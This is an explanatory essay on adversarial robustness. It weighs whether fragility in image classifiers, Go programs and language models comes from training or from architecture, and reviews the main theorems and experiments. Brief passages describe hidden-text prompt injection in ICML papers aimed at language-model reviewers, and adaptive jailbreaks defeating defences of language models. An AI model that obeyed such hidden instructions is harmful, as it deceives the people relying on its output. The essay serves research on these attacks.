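# Are adversarial vulnerabilities caused by training objectives or by architectures?

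## What the question asks

Machine-learning systems that do well on ordinary inputs often fail on inputs chosen to make them fail. This weakness is called adversarial vulnerability, and it occurs in image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models. Some researchers attribute it to the architecture, meaning the network's layers and how they connect. Others attribute it to the training, meaning what the network learns to do and on what data, and they expect a different architecture trained the same way to fail too.

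In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made changes a person can hardly see to photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier then labelled several of them as ostriches, whatever they showed.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to play against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, even though it is bad at Go and loses to amateurs.

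In 2026 the organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, hid text in every submitted paper instructing language models to include two particular phrases in their reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the phrases appeared in 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models.

### Ordinary risk and robust risk

These systems perform well on average but poorly in the worst case, and we can measure each with its own formula. Let f be the trained model, x an input, y the right answer, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

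Ordinary risk = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Robust risk = E[ max L(f(x + d), y) ], taking the maximum over all allowed alterations d

E is the average over inputs as they normally occur. Someone has to choose which alterations are allowed. For images, these are usually all changes that alter no pixel by more than some small amount, so that the right answer stays the same. A model is adversarially vulnerable when its ordinary risk is low and its robust risk is much higher. Papers often report robust accuracy instead, which is the share of inputs the model still gets right when an adversary may alter each one within the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built their training method on the robust-risk formula in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

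A toy example shows how ordinary risk and robust risk differ. Suppose inputs are single numbers, and four of them occur equally often: −3 and −2 are dogs, and 0.4 and 2 are cats. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the adversary may shift any input up or down by at most 1. A rule that answers "cat" above 0 classifies all four correctly, so its ordinary risk is 0. But the adversary can shift 0.4 to −0.6, which the rule classifies as a dog, so its robust risk is 1/4. (A random shift would cause that error only three times in ten, for an average loss of 0.075.) Moving the cut-off to −0.8 keeps the ordinary risk at 0 and lowers the robust risk to 0, because no allowed shift then produces an error.

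Both cut-offs have the same ordinary risk, so minimising that risk does not determine which one training produces. That depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its learning procedure to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Both camps can accept this, but one will say that the training objective should have rewarded the safer cut-off, and the other that a better network would have learned it anyway. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, already noted that standard training does not specify resistance to such inputs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, go further and argue that real images contain non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a small alteration can reverse, so ordinary training actively favours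 the fragile rule. They also allow that vulnerability may have other causes.

The gap between random and chosen alterations is far wider in real networks than in the toy example. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified about half of them correctly. Alterations about a sixteenth as large, chosen to make the network fail, reduced its accuracy to zero.

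The formulas fit images best. A Go adversary alters nothing and only plays legal moves, so in Go the average covers the opponents a program normally meets, and the maximum covers all possible opponents. The matching measure is exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses to its best possible opponent, compared with optimal play. For a language model, the allowed alterations are any text an outsider can get into its input, and these need not be small. In trials that Agarwal and colleagues ran shortly before the submission deadline, the hidden instructions worked more than 80% of the time on most models.

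### The candidate causes

Training adjusts the weights, which are numbers inside f, to make the average loss over the training data small. Five things in that description can vary, and "architecture versus training" groups several of them together.

| Candidate cause | What it is | A change to it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The layers of f and how they connect | Swap in a different type of network of equal size |
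| Size | The number of weights in f | Widen every layer |
| Learning algorithm | The procedure that searches for the weights | Use another update rule, or stop earlier |
| Loss | The penalty L for each answer | Penalise the worst altered version of each input |
| Training distribution | The inputs seen in training and how often each kind occurs | Filter the images, or supply other opponents |

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (Goodfellow et al., 2014) shows how hard it is to separate architecture from training as a cause. It argues that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. If a linear model has n inputs with weights of average magnitude m, an adversary who shifts every input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight changes the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays fixed. Near-linearity seems to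 be an architectural cause, but designers choose near-linear components because they are easy to optimise, so the learning algorithm is also involved. The number of inputs depends on the task, not the network.

Size should be considered separately from design because Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. A small network may fail where a larger one of the same design would succeed. "Training" also covers several factors. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) examines the volume of data, its curation, the training paradigm and model size separately, and finds that the paradigm matters much less than curation and size. A study that varied only the paradigm might have wrongly concluded that training was not a cause.

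Adversarial training, which means training on inputs or opponents chosen to make the current model fail, fits in two rows of the table. Formally, it changes the loss by replacing the ordinary risk formula with the robust-risk formula. In practice, it changes the training distribution, because the network trains on altered inputs instead of the originals. Both changes count as training rather than architecture, so the choice of row matters only for claims that the loss in particular causes the vulnerability.

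Some explanations fit none of the five rows neatly. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that networks become easier to fool as image resolution increases. On one of its datasets, the average squared change per pixel needed to fool the network was about fifteen times smaller at the highest resolution than at the lowest. The paper leaves open whether this comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that vulnerability can arise when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. The overlap occurs because the network has too few dimensions, but its pattern depends on the data. The paper calls this mechanism sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

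### The networks and the training method

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across its input. Each filter computes how well a few neighbouring points match a pattern. The same filter applies everywhere, so an edge is detected the same way in any corner of a photograph. The next layer repeats this process on the output of the previous one. A unit deep in the network therefore depends on a wide area of the input, but mostly through many local steps. This design suits grids, such as photographs and Go boards.

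A transformer first splits its input into pieces, which for text are words or parts of words. For each piece, every layer computes weights for the other pieces and mixes in their contents according to those weights, a step called attention. Two distant pieces can affect each other within a single layer, whereas a CNN might need many. The vision transformer (ViT) applies the same method to small squares of an image. Most large language models are transformers, and they usually receive their instructions and the material to work on as one sequence.

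Self-play with search is a way of training and playing that can use either kind of network. In KataGo, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the network has one output that proposes moves and another that estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program follows promising lines of play, evaluates the positions it reaches and explores the better lines further. The number of positions it examines is its number of visits. The program plays whole games against itself this way, and training then adjusts the move proposals towards the search results and the win estimates towards the actual outcomes. Because the program generates its own training data, an experimenter who changes the network can keep the training method fixed but not the games the network learns from.

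### What would count as a test

A fair test changes one candidate cause, holds the rest fixed and then runs new attacks against the resulting system. Much of the evidence does not meet this standard. Szegedy and colleagues found that image alterations made to fool one network often fool another with different layers, or one trained on a separate set of images. This transfer suggests a shared cause, but the networks had the same task, kind of data and learning method, so the finding does not identify which of these is responsible. Transfer was also very uneven. On handwritten digits, alterations made for one model produced error rates from 2% to 87% in another, and the highest rate was between two linear classifiers that differed only in one training setting.

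Published scores are even harder to compare. *VanillaBench* (2026) notes that papers on robust image classifiers often use different architectures from those at the top of ordinary accuracy leaderboards, and that about a quarter of the robust models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, also use extra training data. A robust model and an ordinary one taken from separate leaderboards may therefore differ in architecture, loss and data at once. To address this, *VanillaBench* includes a baseline with a matching architecture.

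The simplest proper design is to train each of two architectures with each of two training methods. The robust accuracies below are invented, and each pair of rows shows one possible outcome of the same experiment.

| Hypothetical outcome | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only training matters | A | 5% | 50% |
| | B | 5% | 50% |
| Only architecture matters | A | 5% | 5% |
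| | B | 50% | 50% |
| The two interact | A | 5% | 10% |
| | B | 5% | 50% |

If only training matters, scores differ between columns, and if only architecture matters, they differ between rows; statisticians call either pattern a main effect. In the interaction case, adversarial training adds 25 points on average and network B adds 20, but switching to B under ordinary training gains nothing, and adversarial training adds only five points for A. A laboratory that compared architectures only under ordinary training would wrongly report that architecture is irrelevant.

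*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) comes close to a real version of this table. It trains two image classifiers with and without adversarially altered images and measures, among other things, how far images lie from the point where the label changes. The measurements differ much more between training methods than between networks. However, the adversarial training settings differed between the networks, and those settings had more effect than the architecture did. Both networks are also CNNs of the same family, so the result is weak evidence about more distant designs.

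Three claims about architecture are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may not support the others. The first is that the architecture causes the vulnerability, which implies that some other network with the same training would not have it. The second is that the architecture affects how vulnerable a network is, which implies only that some networks do worse than others. A lead of a few points for one design supports only this second claim. The third is that no architecture removes the vulnerability under this training. Experiments cannot establish this because they cannot test every possible network. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Go program still lost after its CNN was replaced with a ViT, but does not rule out that a much deeper ViT or some other design would hold. A proof can cover all architectures, but only under assumptions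 about the data and the loss.

The universal claim must also be read as a claim about whether training produces robust networks, not whether they can exist. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can represent any function to any desired accuracy, including functions that resist attack.

### Why old attacks are not enough

Robust risk takes a maximum over all allowed alterations of an input. Nobody can try every allowed alteration of a photograph, so experimenters run an attack and report the worst result it finds. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that this figure is only a lower bound on the true robust risk, so a low figure may reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence. In the toy case above, an attacker who only shifts inputs upwards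 finds no error in the rule that cuts at 0, and would report a robust risk of 0 when the true value is 1/4.

Uesato and colleagues call the gap between true and measured risk obscurity. It often arises because common attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input raise the loss fastest. A defence that adds randomness, or a processing step with no usable gradient, can block these attacks even though the alterations that fool the model still exist. So the researchers attacked again with a method that needs no gradient and estimates a good direction by comparing the effects of small random changes. A denoising defence for photographs fell from 75% accuracy under attack to 0%, and PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10, fell from 75% to below 10%. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 stayed close to its original 47%, which made it the stronger of the two CIFAR-10 defences,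 the reverse of the ranking under the earlier attacks.

Researchers therefore call for adaptive attacks, which are designed or retrained against the defended model itself. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reported that few defences built to withstand adaptive attacks had succeeded, and that other researchers quickly showed most papers proposing such defences to be incorrect. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where defences that scored well on fixed sets of hostile prompts have failed once the attacker could read the replies and revise the prompts.

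Comparisons of architectures can mislead in the same way, because an attack developed on a CNN and run unchanged on a transformer makes the transformer look more robust than it is. Experiments in Go show how much retraining the attacker can change the result. KataGo's developer trained the program on examples of the cyclic attack, which leads Go programs to form a ring of stones whose danger they misjudge. The original attacker's win rate dropped to 0%, but Tseng and colleagues brought it back to 92% by retraining the attacker with 8% of the computation that the defence had used. A retrained attacker also won 78% of games against their ViT program, with the program searching 65,536 visits per move. The original attacker had won only 2.5% at 512 visits, a result that on its own would suggest the change of architecture had almost removed the vulnerability.

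## Proofs that place the cause in the data and the loss

A proof can cover every allowed change to an input, so its conclusion does not depend on the strength of known attacks. Each proof below assumes a simple data distribution and shows that classifiers for it will be fragile, or that robust ones are hard to learn, whatever their architecture.

### Useful features and fragile ones

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function q that turns an input x into a single number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. They rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 and consider a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1.

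A feature is useful if E[ y·q(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if E[ min y·q(x + d) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, taking the minimum over all allowed alterations d

The first condition means that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. The second means that it still does so on average after an adversary has changed the input to reduce this agreement as much as they can. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition, but the adversary can push its average agreement with the label below zero.

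In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. The simplest loss is the average of −y times that total. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and assuming the two labels are equally common, this loss equals minus the sum, over all features, of weight times usefulness. The expression has no term for robustness, so a feature with a usefulness of 0.3 lowers the loss by the same amount whether or not an adversary can reverse it. Only a loss that averages over the worst alteration of each input penalizes fragile features.

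The definition is looser than the intuition behind it, because a combination of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one could also count as useful and non-robust, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that their experiments on real images rule out this reading, because networks trained on such combinations would not have worked on new images.

### A case where accuracy costs robustness

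*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a model in which accuracy and robustness provably conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of n weak features follows N(hy, 1), a normal distribution with mean hy and variance 1, with h small enough that the feature is only weakly correlated with the label.

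With p = 0.95, n = 10,000 and h = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at 0.03y but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The mean is now three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature alone is right only 95% of the time, so using the average gives higher accuracy.

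If an adversary can shift every feature by up to 0.06, shifting the weak features against the label moves their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The accuracy of the average then falls to about 0.1%, even though each shift is small compared with the feature's own random variation. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

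Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier escapes. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the adversary can shift each feature by 2h or more, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ·p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the right-hand side is 19δ, so a classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19%.

The proof compares ordinary inputs with attacked ones. On 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones point to the true label. Let e be the classifier's error rate on these inputs and c its error rate on the other 95%. Its total error is then δ = 0.05e + 0.95c. The adversary's shift makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. An attacked input whose strong feature is right therefore looks the same as an ordinary input of the other class whose strong feature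 is wrong. The classifier gives both the same answer, but their true labels are opposite, so it is right on the attacked input as often as it is wrong on the ordinary one. Its accuracy on these attacked inputs is therefore e. By the same reasoning, its accuracy on the remaining attacked inputs is c. Its total accuracy under attack is 0.95e + 0.05c, which is at most 19δ.

This argument holds for any layers, weights or training method, even with unlimited data. The adversary does not need to know the classifier, because the same shift works against every accurate one. This may help explain why attacks transfer between real networks.

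The theorem shows that accuracy and robustness conflict on this data, but it does not compare losses. A second theorem by Tsipras and colleagues compares two losses for a linear classifier with weights of fixed overall size. It assumes slightly stronger weak features (h of at least 0.04 when n = 10,000) and p of at most 0.975. Minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% ordinary accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the loss on the worst alterations gives the weak features no weight, and both accuracies equal p. The data and the type of classifier are the same in both cases, so the loss alone accounts for the difference.

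### How much more data robustness can need

A shortage of data can also cause fragility, even where a robust and accurate classifier exists. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes of points scattered around opposite centres in n dimensions. At the noise level studied, one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. If an adversary may shift each coordinate by up to ε, the number of examples needed grows as ε²√n, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. With too few examples, every learning algorithm does about as badly as guessing on the shifted inputs.

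This is because a few noisy examples show only roughly where the centres are. The best estimate of a centre is then small enough in every coordinate for the adversary to cancel it. After that, no architecture trained only on those examples can tell new points from the two classes apart, because the examples don't contain the information needed.

Schmidt and colleagues also found a case where the need for extra data depends on the architecture, instead of applying to every classifier as in their other model. In this case, every coordinate of an input is +1 or −1, and linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any shift smaller than 1, and it can learn robustly from a single example. They added a similar thresholding layer to a CNN for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white,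 and the network needed far fewer examples to become robust. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour images are not close to binary.

Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 47% robust accuracy on new images, about 50 points lower than on its training images. So the network could represent a rule that resisted attack on its training images, but the rule did not generalise to new ones. This fits the idea that the data set is too small, although another design might generalise better from the same images.

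The extra data need not have labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust risk into ordinary error and a term for how much the model's predictions change when inputs are altered. The second term can be measured without labels, so unlabelled images can help reduce it. However, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves for two simple data models that extra examples can widen the gap in test error between robust and ordinary models, and works out when the gap begins to shrink.

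### When the search takes too long

Even with enough data and the right loss, finding a robust classifier may take too much computation. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) first argues that data is seldom the main obstacle. If one of a finite set of candidate classifiers is robust, the number of examples needed to identify it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For the problem that Schmidt and colleagues studied, that number of examples is roughly proportional to n. But the method has to compare all the candidates, and there may be exponentially many.

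Bubeck and colleagues then construct a task that separates the two kinds of learning. A simple linear rule classifies accurately and is quick to learn. A moderate number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier, but finding it takes exponentially many steps for any algorithm that learns from averages over the data instead of the details of individual examples. Most known learning algorithms work this way, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. The construction starts from Gaussian noise and hides two well-separated classes in a few randomly chosen directions. Even in those directions, many of the averages an algorithm could compute match those of plain noise, so the algorithm can learn almost nothing from them about which directions were chosen.

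*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) strengthened the result. In the paper's task, the robust classifier can withstand changes about as large as the inputs. The proof also covers all efficient algorithms, but it relies on a standard cryptographic assumption.

On tasks like these, neither changing the layers nor choosing a better loss would help, because the obstacle is the search itself. The proofs show that such tasks exist, but they give no evidence that recognising photographs is one of them.

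### Limits for any classifier

Some proofs derive a limit on robustness from the geometry of the data. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images come from a generator, a function that turns random Gaussian numbers into an image. They also assume that moving the generator's input by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance. They prove that if a classifier assigns each label to at most half the images, then more than 80% of images lie within 2L of an image with a different label.

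After rescaling, a typical image has a length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) of at least about √k. With L = 1 and k = 10,000, a change of about 2% of that length is enough to fool any classifier on most images. This is because, in many dimensions, a region of any shape that holds half of a Gaussian's probability is close to almost all of the rest.

Measurements on real networks suggest that this limit explains little of their weakness. Fawzi and colleagues fitted a generator to CIFAR-10 and calculated that changes of at most 10% of an image's norm are enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of images. An ordinary network reached that failure rate with changes of 0.02%, and an adversarially trained one with 0.2%, so both are far more fragile than the bound requires. Schmidt and colleagues object that such a bound applies equally to human vision, so it cannot explain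 why alterations that fool networks leave people unaffected. Fawzi and colleagues agree that the bound applies to human vision, and add that if people are robust, natural images do not come from a smooth generator with very many inputs.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a similar limit without a generator. They treat an image as a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, with one dimension per pixel value. Let U be the highest density that a class of images reaches anywhere in the cube, where U = 1 means that the class fills the cube evenly. Consider a class whose label covers at most half the cube. The classifier gets a random image of that class wrong, or a change of length ε can fool it, with probability at least

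1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 99.97%. But real images of one class resemble each other, so they are concentrated in small parts of the cube, which makes U very large. Once U exceeds about 3,400, the formula at ε = 1 gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether the number of pixels matters in itself. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness grows in proportion to the image's length. But ordinarily trained networks became much easier to fool as the images grew. Adversarially trained networks withstood changes that grew in step with the images, as the theorem predicts. Training can therefore make ordinary networks more fragile at high resolution even when the geometry is no less favourable. The researchers call the question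 in their title ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the adversary's strength and how alterations are measured.

### The separation objection

If accuracy and robustness conflict in real images, images of different classes must lie close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether they do. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference at any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distances they found, excluding a few duplicate or very noisy images.

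| Image set | Between a test image and a training image of another class | Between training images of different classes | Usual limit on an alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

In every row, the distances are more than twice the usual limit, so no allowed alteration moves an image even halfway to another class. Yang and colleagues prove that this separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from the dogs. After any alteration smaller than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from the dogs, so the classifier still labels it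 correctly.

The model of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet this condition. Its bell curves extend indefinitely, so the classes overlap, and its strong feature is sometimes wrong. It also requires an adversary who can shift a weak feature by the full distance between its means for the two classes, whereas the usual limits on changes to images are less than half the gap between classes.

Yang and colleagues measured only samples, and the full range of possible images may contain closer pairs. Their classifier also depends on the distance to every image a class could contain, which no training set provides. The theorem doesn't establish how large a network must be to compute such a function, a question the later law of robustness addresses. In practice, trained networks are much less robust than the theorem allows. On CIFAR-10, their ordinarily trained network had 93.8% ordinary accuracy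 and 0% robust accuracy. The most robust of the methods they first compared reached 48.6% robust accuracy, but its ordinary accuracy was about nine points lower. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised robust accuracy to 52.3%. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the remaining gap, but they list better architectures among the possible remedies.

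If these samples are representative, a classifier can be both accurate and robust on the four image sets, at least for alterations of the usual size. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues still holds for the model it assumes, but it cannot explain why networks fail on these images. The limits that Fawzi and Shafahi and their colleagues derived are also mathematically valid, but they do not rule out robustness here. The hardness results are unaffected, because they use tasks constructed to have robust classifiers.

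The argument about the amount of data still holds in part. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) covers classes that a straight boundary can separate. If the gap between the classes is only just wide enough for the adversary's alterations, robust learning may still need a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions, in cases where accurate learning is easier. If the gap is wider, a number that does not depend on the dimension is enough. The gaps in the table are wide, but those measurements do not show that a straight boundary could separate the images.

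The argument about the loss also holds, because a loss can favour fragile features even when a robust classifier would be just as accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe data on which any standard loss leads to an accurate but fragile classifier, although a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

A small change to the model of Tsipras and colleagues shows how this can happen. In the changed model, the strong feature always equals the label (p = 1), and the weak features still have h = 0.03. The classes are now far apart, and the strong feature alone gives 100% accuracy with or without an attack. But if training minimises the simple loss of Ilyas and colleagues, with a fixed limit on the sum of the squared weights, each weight becomes proportional to the usefulness of its feature. The strong feature's weight and each weak feature's weight are then in the ratio 1 to 0.03, but the 10,000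 weak features together outweigh the strong one by nine to one. Ordinary accuracy is 99.96%, and shifts of 0.06 reduce it to about 0.4%.

The result depends on which ordinary loss is used. The hinge loss, which Tsipras and colleagues used, penalises an input only if y times the classifier's total is below 1. If the squared weights must sum to 1, putting all the weight on the strong feature makes y times the total exactly 1 for every input, so the loss is zero. Any weight on the noisy weak features would sometimes bring it below 1. Training with the hinge loss therefore finds the robust classifier, even though this loss doesn't account for an adversary either. In this example, fragility depends on both the shape of the loss and the limit on the weights, which is part of the inductive bias.

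## Proofs that place the cause in the network and how it learns

Other theorists have also traced fragility to the network and its learning procedure. Many of them start with untrained networks, whose weights are random, so neither an objective nor a data set can explain how these networks behave.

### Networks with random weights

The simplest case is a classifier that multiplies each of d inputs by a random weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. If w is the list of weights and x is the input, the shortest change that flips the sign moves x straight against w. Its length is

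|w·x| / |w| = |x|·|cos θ|

where θ is the angle between w and x. When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given input, and cos θ is typically about 1/√d.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. A change 1/388 as long as the photograph is therefore enough to flip the decisions of about two-thirds of random linear classifiers, and a change twice that size flips about 95% of them. If the pixel values are near 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, the smaller change averages a third of one brightness step. Random noise would have to be about as long as the photograph to do the same, because the noise, like the photograph, is mostly perpendicular to w.

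*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* also studies attackers who can change an image only within a limited set of directions. In the linear case, an attacker confined to k random dimensions needs a change of about |x|/√k. With 1,000 of 150,528 dimensions, the attacker could still flip the sign with a change of about 3% of |x|, the photograph's length.

Real networks are nonlinear because they apply an activation function between layers, most often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that most ReLU networks with random weights are still about as fragile as the linear classifier. For any fixed input x, following the gradient for a distance of about |x|/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, almost always flips the output's sign.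 Their proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before.

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues dropped that requirement for networks with one hidden layer, and showed that one step along the gradient is enough to change the sign of the output. For an input of length √d, the output is typically about 1, and the length of the gradient does not depend on d. The gradient also stays nearly the same over any distance much shorter than √d, so the network is almost linear within that distance and a step of roughly constant length changes the sign. This supports the linearity explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues.

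Bubeck and colleagues also ran the attack on 100 random networks, using 100 inputs for each. It succeeded every time on networks with one hidden layer, more than 50 input dimensions and more than 50 neurons. Networks with up to six hidden layers gave the same result once they were large enough.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) later extended the two-layer result to other activation functions. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, covered deeper networks, as long as the depth stays fixed while the layers get wider. The proof requires widths far beyond those of any real network, even with one hidden layer, so the experiments are better evidence about networks of practical size. Bartlett and his colleagues also proved that depth can remove the vulnerability. If the number of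 layers grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random network gives nearly the same output for every input, so no small change can flip the output, but the network is also useless as a classifier.

Daniely and Schacham contrast their theorem with those of Fawzi, Shafahi and their colleagues, which derive fragility from the distribution of inputs. The random-network theorems hold for any distribution, including those for which a robust classifier exists, so they place the cause in the network. But they give little reason to prefer one architecture to another, because shallow, deep, smooth and ReLU networks behave alike.

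The proofs assume that the weights are random and independent, which is no longer true after training. A random network also has no right answers, so flipping its output isn't an error in the way that mislabelling a photograph is. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test, training networks of two to eight layers to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They scaled each image to a length of 28, and a change of a few units flipped the answer for most images. That is more than the one unit the theory suggests for random weights, but it is still small compared with the image's length.

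### How starting weights make large images fragile

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, calculated that when an adversary may shift each of an image's d pixel values by up to ε, the damage is about ε√d. The formula of Goodfellow and colleagues for a linear model suggests that the damage would grow in proportion to d if the weights stayed the same size. But engineers give a network smaller starting weights when it has more inputs, about 1/√d each, to keep signals equally strong from layer to layer, which reduces the damage from about εd to ε·d/√d.

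They proved that untrained networks follow this rule for almost any arrangement of fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLUs. A pixel can affect the output through many paths, but the standard starting weights exactly offset the number of paths, so the result does not depend on the layout. The proof does not cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are common in modern CNNs and transformers, but the researchers expect the same principles to apply to them.

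The proof also assumes independent weights, so the researchers checked whether the rule holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a CNN with the same number of weights at each size. After ordinary training, the gradients still grew with √d, which rises eightfold from the smallest images to the largest, while ordinary accuracy did not change. Because copying pixels adds no information and makes the task no harder, the researchers attribute the vulnerability to the classifiers rather than the images.

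Strong enough adversarial training of the same networks removed this growth, so the architecture does not make it unavoidable. The starting weights are part of the learning procedure, but simply shrinking them is not a fix, because the signal in a deep network would then fade before reaching the output.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training went on, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on new ones. On new images, the gradients also grew with √d. The researchers suggest that away from its training images, a network may return to the properties it had before training, which is one way the random-network results might apply to trained networks. They also found that training past the point where the loss on new images stopped falling made the networks slightly more accurate but much more fragile. When to stop is a choice about the learning algorithm, and it changed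 robustness while the architecture and data stayed the same.

### When gradient descent picks the fragile network

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can end at a fragile network even when a robust one of the same size fits the data equally well. Their proof covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and training points that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

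Their simplest example has d training points, each of length √d and each along its own axis. Half have the label +1 and half −1. With d = 10,000, every point is 100 units long. Two networks, each with one neuron per training point, both classify all the points correctly:

| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| When a neuron responds | Its coordinate is above 50 | Its coordinate is above 0 |
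| Output on each training point | +1 or −1, as labelled | +1 or −1, as labelled |
| Change needed to flip a label | At least 50 | 2.83 or less |
| Sum of squared weights per neuron | 2.0004 | 1.0001 |

To attack a positive point in the fragile network, the adversary adds 0.04 along each of the 5,000 axes that belong to negative points. Each negative neuron then contributes −0.0004, so together they contribute −2, and the output falls from +1 to −1. The change has a length of only 2.83. The same change does not affect the robust network's output, because a coordinate of 0.04 is far below the threshold of 50.

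Ordinary training favours the fragile network because of how it treats weights. Once the network classifies every training point correctly, making all the weights larger keeps lowering the usual logistic loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, and what matters is their direction. Earlier theorems showed that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, approaches a direction that meets the first-order conditions for this problem:

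minimise the sum of squared weights, subject to y·f(x) ≥ 1 for every training point

A threshold requires larger weights, as the table shows, and does not reduce the loss on the training points. In a linear classifier without a threshold, the smallest weights that satisfy the constraint also give the greatest distance between the training points and the boundary. Vardi and colleagues show that this no longer holds in a network with a hidden layer, where small weights and robustness can conflict.

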